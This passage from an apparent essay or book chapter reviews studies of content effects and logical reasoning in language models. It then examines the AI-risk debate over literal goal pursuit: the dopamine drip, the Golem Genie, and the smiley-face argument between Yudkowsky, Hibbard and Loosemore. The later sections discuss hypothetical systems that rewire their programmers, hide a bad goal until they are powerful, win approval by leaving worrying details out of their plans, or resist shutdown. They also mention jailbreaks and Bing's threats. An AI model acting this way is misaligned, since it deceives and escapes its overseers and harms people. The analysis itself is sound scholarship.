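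So the results only partly reconcile the two traditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a psychologist could ignore a network that implements a symbolic machine. But a psychologist who ignored these networks would miss the ways they depart from such a machine, and could not predict when a heuristic will fail or when a network will lose track of which filler belongs to which role. Someone who refused to use the concept of roles, however, would struggle to explain why a patch changes the answer from "stone" to "paper".

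Whether to call a network "symbolic" is partly the analyst's choice. Wessel calls what seems to be the same circuit "symbolic" in one title and "compositional" in the other, with the same accuracy figures. The word is also applied to Li and Webb's networks, whose machinery differs from Llama3-70B's, so it can't refer to any particular arrangement of parts. But evidence limits the choice, because a summary in terms of roles predicts what will happen when someone changes the network's activity and keeps every word the same, and that prediction could have been wrong. "Symbolic" is true of the network's procedure where such predictions hold for new words and new rules, and otherwise describes only the analyst's summary.

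These tasks also differ from formal logic, because completing "stone, paper" requires the model to copy the right word, not to judge whether a conclusion follows from premises. They differ even more from the refund rule, which is stated in words, because the model has to infer their pattern from examples. To test the refund rule in a comparable way, researchers could copy the activity for "refund amount" from one email to another and check whether the $500 limit now applied to the other sum, for funerals as well as dishwashers.

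## Where model reasoning depends on content and where it is exact

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning depends on content without looking inside the model. They change what a problem is about, keep its logical form, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. A difference in accuracy is a content effect. Such experiments have found large content effects in some models and almost none in others, depending on the task.

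### Milwaukee, a painting and a stove

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models very short stories about everyday events. Each story had a blank and two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In one story, Milwaukee is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must choose whether Milwaukee is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, because turning around doesn't change where Ali or Milwaukee is. Another version replaces Milwaukee with a painting, and the answer is the same.

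People were right 71 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87. Gemma-4-12b, a smaller open model, scored 61, but its errors resembled people's more closely than any other model's did. The stories came in 22 combinations of topic and question format, and Gemma mostly got the same combinations wrong as people often did (r = 0.89).

Content had a small effect on answers to the direction problem. People were right 64 per cent of the time about distant places such as cities and 58 per cent about nearby things such as paintings, and the margins of error overlap. Other effects were much larger. In one story, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79 per cent of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When the story used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent answered correctly.

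When a second group of people were retested later in the session on the questions they had got wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer and defend it in writing, so these errors were not just lapses of attention.

But "warmer" may be a sensible answer about the stew, because people usually assume that a storyteller mentions a stove for a reason, and stoves heat stew. If so, the content affected how people understood the situation, and they may have reasoned well from that understanding. The painting is a better test because no reasonable reading puts it to the south, but its effect is much smaller.

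Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the parts of Gemma-4-12b that make its answers resemble people's. For each story, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "North of" with "South of". Three more variants changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. For individual attention heads, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two answers would change if the head's activity on the original story were replaced with its activity on a variant. Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the content.

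Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan found the same pattern across 15 models. Accuracy also fell more when they removed the content-sensitive heads, so these heads contribute to correct answers as well as mistakes.

This is good evidence that quick answers from these models depend on mechanisms that are sensitive to content. The researchers scored each open model on its top immediate answer, with no chain of thought. They could not inspect the strongest models, which resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes.

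This is weaker evidence about people, because nobody can run patching experiments on human brains. A model might also learn human errors from human writing without sharing the mechanism behind them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists training text as one of three sources of such biases, along with the transformer's architecture and training on human ratings.

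### Syllogisms with blargs and zimons

The stories require knowledge of the world, so a purely formal reasoner could not answer them without extra premises. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and the premises are all a reasoner needs to judge whether the conclusion follows. An example is "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers".

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the other order, and one with both changes. Every model had to answer "correct" or "incorrect". These are some of the results, in per cent:

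| Model | Accuracy | Valid syllogisms accepted | Accuracy where logic and belief agree | Accuracy where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 46.7 | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 |

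Gemini 2.5 Flash never accepted an invalid syllogism, and it gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99.2 per cent of the time. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-OSS-20B has less than a third as many weights as Llama 3.3 70B. Training probably matters more. For example, GPT-OSS-20B learned to write out reasoning before it answers, so its one-word reply isn't necessarily intuitive.

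Part of the gap between the last two columns, which seems to show that weak models go by what is believable, comes from how the researchers sorted the syllogisms. They counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second. Llama 3.2 3B comes close to doing this, as it rejected 84 per cent of valid syllogisms. Gemma 3 27B has the opposite problem. It accepted 93 per cent of the valid syllogisms but also more than half of the invalid ones, which would explain why its gap runs the other way. The sorting can't explain the best results, because a model that is right about 99 per cent of the time in both groups can show little bias.

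*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether seven models could tell if a set of conditions could all be true together, with each problem in six different wordings. A model that answered "yes" also had to give an assignment of true and false that satisfied every condition. A model that habitually answers "yes" can score well on the yes-or-no question, but the habit doesn't help it find a correct assignment.

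### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version, the cowboy stays three days and rides out on Monday, so Friday is just the day of the week he arrived.

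Nine models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, they gave a clever answer to a straightforward question. The 100 human participants answered 50.5 per cent of the real riddles correctly and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones.

Memorisation explains part of this. When given the first 40 per cent of each real riddle, some models reproduced the rest almost word for word in up to 43 per cent of cases. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is strong evidence of retrieval by resemblance.

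Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops, although it scored 99.3 per cent on the syllogisms. But the two studies tested the models under different conditions. In the riddle study, the models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation with extended reasoning turned off, so the study measured something close to intuition. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better and usually recognised when there was no trick.

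People and models therefore made similar errors about stoves and paintings, and opposite errors about riddles. A model can make mistakes because it follows patterns that people don't, such as the wording of a famous puzzle, so an instruction that is clear to people may still mislead it.

### Kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi

Two older tests started much of the public argument about whether models reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

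*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models without a chain of thought did better on easy versions, models with one did better on medium versions, and both failed on hard versions regardless of how much computation they had. Many readers took the failure as proof that the models had no general method.

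Two papers soon raised objections. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across, so no model could have passed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models ran out of space for their output. It estimates 10 tokens a move, so listing the moves for 15 disks once takes about 330,000 tokens.

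Even without a length limit, a good but imperfect method can be expected to fail suddenly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the shortest solutions as 2ᴺ − 1 moves for a puzzle with N disks and (N + 1)² − 1 moves for one with N checkers of each colour. For N = 10, these are 1,023 and 120 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself would solve the first puzzle 36 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. The original results are real, but they don't show whether a model has no method or has one and makes occasional slips.

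*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) still found limits when a model had to pick the next step of a proof from several candidates. The model's accuracy fell toward chance as it had to look further ahead to see which step led to the conclusion.

Newer models are far better at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A model with that score can do Oliver's sum, but the score doesn't show whether an irrelevant remark could still mislead it, because FrontierMath problems are not designed to distract.

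### From content effects to "not reasoning"

Critics often use results like these in the following argument:

1. A system that really reasons does equally well on any two problems with the same form.
2. Language models do better on some contents than on others.
3. So language models match patterns and don't reason.

The first premise would also rule people out as reasoners. They do far better at Wason's selection task when it is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, and hardly anyone in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment treated stew like coffee. If "reasons" means "reasons formally", the argument works, but its conclusion is only that models, like people, don't rely on form alone on these problems.

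The second premise is true of some models on some tasks. It barely holds for Gemini 2.5 Flash on syllogisms, where believability made less than one percentage point of difference. So one model's errors about robins or riddles can't support a conclusion about all language models.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because content can matter before reasoning starts. Suppose someone translated the stew story into logical notation for a theorem prover. The translator would have to decide whether the stew was on its way to the stove, and would probably decide differently for coffee. The translator and prover together would then show a content effect, even though every inference was exact. And if Smolensky was right, a network can carry out a stated rule by completing patterns, so matching patterns does not rule out reasoning.

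Equal accuracy doesn't prove the opposite conclusion either. Each of a syllogism's three statements takes one of four forms, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 types. A system could be equally accurate by storing whether each type is valid, without deriving anything.

### The argument that training can't produce logic

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make a stronger claim than the critics above. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, they argue that no amount of training data can enable a network to recognise every valid syllogism and find a counterexample to every invalid one. They give three reasons.

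"All A are B" and "all B are C" together imply that all A are C and, if there are any As, that some A are C. A language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 100 per cent, so it can't give 100 per cent to both "all" and "some". It can divide its probability between them, which does little harm because both conclusions are valid and whichever one it writes will be right. If someone asks about each conclusion separately, the model can answer "valid" with nearly 100 per cent probability both times.

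A network that gets right answers for bad reasons can still improve, because training doesn't have to end when accuracy reaches 100 per cent. Training reduces a measure of error that usually stays above zero after every answer is right. This is why the small network that learned to add on a circle went on to find a general method long after it had memorised its training pairs. Developers can reward correct explanations as well as correct answers.

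The remaining reason is that networks learn to fill in what is missing. This helps in recognising a half-hidden cup but is a mistake in logic, where a reasoner may use only what the premises contain. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Euler Net, a small network that reads syllogisms as pictures of overlapping circles. It scored 99.8 per cent on its standard test but 56 per cent on randomly drawn circles. Nineteen rounds of training on its own mistakes raised the lower score to 97.8 per cent, but it still sometimes treated half a circle as a whole one. A language model that reads sentences may have a similar weakness, but a test on circles can't establish that.

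In a more informative test, they gave GPT-5 all 256 types of syllogism in four styles, from ordinary words to long random strings of letters. Its verdicts were right 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the verdict and the explanation were both right only 90 to 93 per cent of the time. With random strings, it got all 256 verdicts right but 25 explanations wrong. Anyone who relied on the explanations to learn how GPT-5 reached its verdicts would sometimes be misled, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1.

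Dong and colleagues are right that a perfect test score doesn't prove a perfect method, because there are endlessly many ways to word each type of syllogism. But a network could still learn a perfect method, even if tests couldn't prove that it had. People trust a theorem prover on untested cases because they can read its rules, and they could trust a network the same way if they understood its mechanism well enough.

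### Games that don't explain their rules

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a simple video game by experiment, without being told them. Neither memory nor a table of 256 verdicts can provide this ability. At each turn the model receives only a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so trying actions at random scores badly.

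The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 per cent in March 2026 to 7.78 per cent in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent in a special one. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November, again only with the special setup. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard one.

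In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher number. The gap is informative because the weights are the same in both setups, and what changed was how much earlier work the later forward passes could use. This agrees with the experiments in which erasing a chain of thought made accuracy fall sharply.

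The notes look much like formal reasoning. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For example, the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists three changes to coloured mechanisms in order. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs that simulated the game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

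Other systems also depend on written rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that use a few actions to test a guess about a game, then record the guess in a file as confirmed or ruled out. The agents scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard using an open model that ran on a single graphics card and whose weights had not been trained on the test games.

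These systems divide the work roughly as Smolensky imagined. The network guesses the rule without a formula for doing so. Once the rule is written as a program, a computer applies it exactly, whatever the coloured squares represent. This works well in ARC-AGI-3 because each game has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize cautions that the real world is more open-ended. For example, a program for handling refunds would still need someone to decide which emails count as refund requests.

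### How a network and a proof checker work together

In mathematics the rules of inference are known in advance, so a program can check every step. Suppose a network has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library defines a number as even if it equals some whole number plus itself. The network can therefore write a as k + k and b as m + m, and must then find a number that gives a + b when added to itself. If it proposes k + m, Lean uses the laws of addition to confirm that

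(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

and accepts the proof. If it proposes k × m, the two sides don't match and Lean returns an error. The network can read the error and try again.

A long proof works the same way, with thousands of small steps. Even a very unreliable network is useful, because Lean rejects every invalid attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a valid proof, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one valid proof about 99 per cent of the time.

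An early success of this method came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down. Trying a few values suggests the answer. For α = 2 the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n, which equals n(n + 1) and is always a multiple of n. For α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The answer is the even integers. Spotting this takes only a good guess, but a proof has to rule out every other real number, including all the fractions and irrational numbers that nobody tried. People translated the question into Lean, AlphaProof proposed the answer and the proof, and Lean checked that no case was missing.

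The machine-checked proof of November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP settled a much harder question, open since the 1970s, about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products and differ only in the signs. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, yet its determinant can be computed in a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means that no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Testing could not establish this, because it is a statement about every possible scheme, including those nobody has thought of.

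A proof with a wrong definition of "permanent" could pass every check without proving the intended claim, so people still have to read the formal statement. A checker accepts a valid proof whatever produced it, even a program that printed every possible text in order of length.

Such a program would never finish in practice. If each step of a proof has 1,000 possible continuations, there are 10³⁰⁰ candidate proofs of 100 steps, so a network that finds a valid one in a reasonable time must be extremely good at choosing which steps to try. Models have done this for questions whose answers nobody could have memorised. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of the cycle double cover conjecture, which GPT-5.6 Sol had solved by July. The conjecture is that if points are joined by lines so that removing any single line leaves the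 points connected, some set of closed loops uses each line exactly twice. Solving it shows that the model could find a good argument, but not whether it searched by something like logic or by a very refined sense of which steps are promising.

### Which versions of the pattern-matching claim survive

"It's only pattern matching" can mean several things, and the evidence affects them differently:

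- If it means that models only repeat answers from their training text, it is false. No text contained a solution to the cycle double cover conjecture, or the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unseen games. Models do sometimes answer this way, as the altered riddles show.
- If it means that a network can't produce formally valid reasoning, it is also false. AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs passed Lean, which accepts nothing else.
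- If it means that content always distorts a model's logic, the syllogism results count heavily against it. But models still make content-dependent mistakes when they answer quickly about everyday situations, which is where most instructions apply. A model might compare $640 with $500 perfectly and still fail to recognise a polite letter about a funeral as a request for a refund.
- If it means that each token comes from pattern processing, it is true of every language model, including one that has just written a flawless proof.
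- If it means that models find their proofs by resemblance and not by applying rules, nobody yet knows. A proof checker can't answer the question, and the mechanisms that researchers have traced so far belong to much simpler tasks.

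## Whether a capable system would follow the letter of its goal

A customer-service system can break its refund rule by failing to notice that the rule applies. Many writers on AI risk worry about nearly the opposite failure, in which a system far more capable than people consistently pursues its stated goal and does something its programmers never wanted. In the best-known example, the goal is human happiness, and the system puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain respond to rewards. Critics reply that only a machine that reasons by rigid logic would do this, and that no such machine could become capable enough to be dangerous.

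### The literal genie

The psychologist Gary Marcus used the dopamine drip as an example in *The New Yorker* in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a similar example. A machine told to maximise happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars, if that were easier than building a world that suits them as they are.

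*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the idea with a story about an unstoppable genie. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when people must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it to. The genie is powerful enough to use methods nobody expected. It is also literal, so it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

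They try out several principles on it:

- To maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have. If "pleasure" means activity in certain parts of the human brain, the genie might operate on people so that lying on the ground produces as much of it as possible.
- To minimise human suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone.
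- To satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Their present desires conflict with other people's and often with one another, so changing the desires is easier than satisfying them.

Muehlhauser and Helm use these cases to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They use the word "superoptimizer" instead of "intelligent", because people associate intelligence with traits such as modesty and honesty. A superoptimizer is a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. By that standard, killing everyone doesn't show that the genie is stupid.

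### Smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the problem doesn't need a goal stated in words. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic value, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to recognise smiles might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A powerful enough machine that took its values from this network might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

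In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answers that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because Yudkowsky imagines a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard had already commented on Yudkowsky's draft that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize expressions better than any person could.

Yudkowsky agrees that the machine could tell them apart, but says in an email to Hibbard (2006) that this is different from classifying them the way Hibbard hopes. Two pictures that differ by one pixel are easy to tell apart, but nothing in either picture labels it a good example of a smile.

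*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows how many classifications can fit the same training examples. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled image rules out half of the ways that remain, so a million labels reduce the exponent 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ by only a million. How a network learns determines which of the remaining ways it ends up with.

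He illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about a network the US Army wanted to use to detect camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified all the photographs the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect clouds. They could have used the same photographs and labels to train a cloud detector.

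A perfect smile detector would not be enough either, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the machine would appear to work as intended.

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix in advance how the machine would recognize happiness. He wanted it to keep learning what happiness is, partly from whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in this plan, since the machine might count tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Continued learning helps if people can correct the machine about a new case before it acts, but not if it acts first and irreversibly. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence wouldn't mistake a smiley for a face, but Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on such a mistake.

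### Loosemore's two designs

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes Hibbard's side and offers a diagnosis. He thinks people find these stories plausible because they assume that every intelligent machine will have one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. He contrasts it with a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence:

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
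|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols that each stand for something in the world | Units that may have no clear meaning on their own |
| Reasoning | Truth-preserving operations on statements | Units adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints |
| Goals | Explicit goal statements, with a number for how desirable each state of the world is | Spread over the same constraints as the rest of its thinking |
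| Examples at or near human level | None | About seven billion people |

The swarm design is close to the settling networks that Hinton used to define intuitive inference. A constraint is weak if the others can outweigh it. Suppose a unit stands for the plan to put everyone on a drip. It gets +5 because the drip raises pleasure, −2 because people object, −2 because the plan takes away their choice, −1 because nobody would call the result a good life, and −3 because the programmers say it is wrong. The total is −3, so the system rejects the plan. That rejection can also weaken the system's assumption that pleasure is all there is to happiness. In a logical system, a goal statement that mentions only pleasure could decide the outcome by itself.

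### The argument from fallibility

Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The drip stories require a logic-based system with explicit goal statements that never doubts a conclusion once it has reached it. Loosemore calls this rigidity the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
2. Any system clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
3. No coherent system could know this and still act as if its conclusions were always right.
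4. So anyone who built such a system would find that it noticed the contradiction and redesigned itself to remove it.
5. The best redesign would take as much context into account as possible, which would make it a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence.

If this is right, even a badly designed system would never carry out the drip plan.

To support the second premise, Loosemore lists things the system would know about itself: many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, what it knows today may turn out to be false, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. He says he does not expect the machine to share human values. He objects only that it would be inconsistent, whatever its values were.

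The second premise is hard to dispute. The others depend on what kind of mistake the drip plan is.

### A mistake in the reasoning or in the goal

Loosemore's logical design chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world s. P is the probability that the action leads to that state, and U is how desirable the state is. What the system believes about the world is in P, and its goal is in U.

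Suppose programmers define U as people's average pleasure on a scale from 0 to 100. The system estimates that a drip meant to produce pleasure has a 90 per cent chance of working. Success would give 100 and failure 0, so the drip's expected utility is 90. Better hospitals and shorter working hours would give 60 for certain. The programmers then warn that the system's reasoning is fallible, and it lowers its estimate to 75 per cent. The drip still scores higher, by 75 to 60. At 50 per cent, the system would drop the plan, but only because the drip might fail to produce pleasure. The system allows for error in everything except its definition of success, and nothing in the formula is contradictory.

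An online discussion of Loosemore's essay, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, opens with the objection that the machine would understand the protests and change its beliefs, but those beliefs would have little effect on its goals. Another participant suggests that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for Loosemore's doctrine.

Loosemore replies that he was describing behaviour. He means a system that has overwhelming evidence that an action is inconsistent with its goal statement, but takes it anyway because it fits a literal reading of the statement. He adds that Steve Omohundro, who had predicted that goal-driven machines would resist being switched off, readily agreed in conversation that he was assuming systems that behave this way.

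Loosemore's reply works for some goals. If the goal is "human happiness" and the system fills in the details from everything it knows about happiness, the evidence against the drip is evidence that the drip won't achieve the goal. If the goal is a particular state of brain chemistry, the same evidence is irrelevant. A participant in the discussion suggests that the two sides keep misunderstanding each other because one imagines a goal with a detailed definition, while the other imagines a goal that leaves the details to later investigation or to people.

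Designers could build a system that is uncertain about its goal. Suppose it assigns equal probability to its programmers having wanted pleasure and to their having wanted something else, by which the drip scores −1,000. The drip's expected utility is then 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −455, so the system would choose better hospitals if they score 60 either way. A protest now matters, because it makes the second possibility more likely. But the earlier system would not become uncertain about its goal just by knowing that it makes mistakes about facts. Designers would also have to specify what counts as evidence about the goal, and an error there could be as harmful as an error in the goal. A participant in the discussion points out that if a system can change its values, the process for changing them stays fixed.

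### Understanding an instruction and being moved by it

MIRI's supporters sum up their view in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". The genie may know that nobody wanted the drip, but it won't act on this knowledge unless something makes people's wishes affect its choices. Similarly, Yudkowsky's imagined mind could believe that saving a toddler was "fuzzle" and still do nothing.

A mind can know where its goals came from without adopting the purpose behind them. People understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, for example, yet many of them use contraception. Learning why the desire evolved gives them no reason to think they have misunderstood what they want. The comparison with programmed systems is imperfect, because programmers have intentions and natural selection does not.

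One remedy is to program the system to do what its programmers mean. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky warns that programmers can get this wrong too. If they tell a system to maximise their satisfaction with its code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code. Loosemore asks why a system that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. In a longer version of the essay, he says that Yudkowsky tacitly lets efficiency override every other instruction, and that designers could give efficiency a low priority.

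Loosemore is right about systems that need approval before they act, because "Do nothing until we approve" doesn't reward a system for producing approval. But a system that maximises approval gains as much from rewiring a programmer as from persuading one, so Yudkowsky is right about systems of that kind. Requiring approval removes the incentive to rewire programmers but leaves subtler problems. Without lying, a system might make approval likely by leaving out of its plan's description whatever would have worried the programmers. Ruling this out requires a definition of a fair description, which is about as hard to write as a definition of happiness.

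### Whether the flaw would show early

Another of Loosemore's arguments against the drip doesn't require the system to redesign itself. A machine that ignores overwhelming evidence when it plans the drip has probably ignored evidence from the start, so it would learn too little about the world to outwit anyone. In the discussion, he says he seriously believes that certain planners would produce the behaviour in the stories, but that he doesn't worry because they would never become capable enough to be dangerous.

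This is convincing for a system that never doubts its factual beliefs. A machine that wouldn't revise its beliefs about chemistry could hardly invent a drip for eight billion people. But a machine can revise those beliefs every day and keep the same goal. A fixed goal needn't slow its learning, since accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal.

A bad goal may also stay hidden. Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser pleases people for as long as that is the best way to get smiles. During that time, it may behave identically to a system whose goal is to make people happy.

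The redesign is doubtful for a similar reason. A system that values only pleasure would judge a proposed change by how much pleasure it would lead to. It might adopt a swarm design to improve its beliefs, but listening to protests would lead it to produce fewer drips, so that part of the redesign would be a loss by its present goal. Loosemore's argument requires the system to treat its goal as a revisable belief from the start. In the discussion, he calls the distinction between final and intermediate goals artificial and suggests dropping the special status of final goals, with many contextual constraints keeping the system from drifting. This is a reasonable design proposal, but it doesn't show that a system with another design would adopt it.

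### Goals spread over many weights

Loosemore allows a logical system to contain a neural network, for example to process images. He could therefore classify Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser as logical, with a planner at its core and a network attached. But the failure in that example comes from the network, which learned a boundary between smiles and everything else that its designers didn't intend. Replacing the planner with a second network would not change that boundary, so pattern processing does not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

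A swarm can also go wrong if training gives a constraint a bad weight. In the example above, the drip lost because its support from pleasure was only +5. If that weight had been +15, the total would have been +7 and the drip would have won, however many constraints the system had considered. Training may never include a case that would reveal such a weight. Loosemore's main evidence that swarms are safe is people, but people vary enormously in how they treat others, and none of them has had a superintelligence's power.

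Logical goals have the advantage that people can read them. A reviewer who finds the line "maximise average pleasure" can object before anyone runs the program. A single line is also easy to correct, although Loosemore considers an explicit goal dangerous because one mistake in it can ruin everything. The tank detector contained no line such as "look for clouds" for a reviewer to find. Researchers would have to discover such a goal from the network's behaviour or by intervening on its internal activity, and they have used such interventions mainly to study much simpler things, such as sums and word order.

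### Language models and common sense

Loosemore predicted that logic-based designs would fail and that designs closer to neural networks would produce real intelligence. This prediction has held up well, since the most capable systems today are neural networks, although transformers don't settle the way his swarm does.

Language models read most instructions with common sense. If a shop tells a model to keep its customers happy, the model will normally answer their questions politely. It won't suggest drugging them, and it can explain why that would be wrong. The model learned from ordinary text what people usually mean by "happy", so nobody had to define the word for it.

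In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett discusses whether MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic because GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He is careful not to claim that they expected AI to misunderstand human values. They had always said a superintelligence would understand those values, so a model's good answers about ethics don't refute the slogan about the genie.

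GPT-4's conduct is better evidence. Matthew Barnett grants in his *Shortform* that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but thinks it more likely that its training simply generalised in a natural way. He adds that this doesn't show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align with the goals their designers intend. GPT-4 does at least show that developers can build a system that, unlike the Golem Genie, usually acts on the ordinary meaning of a request.

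The record doesn't support Loosemore's stronger claim that swarm-like systems would be inherently stable. Users have found many prompts, called jailbreaks, that get models to break their own rules, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

### Rewards written in code

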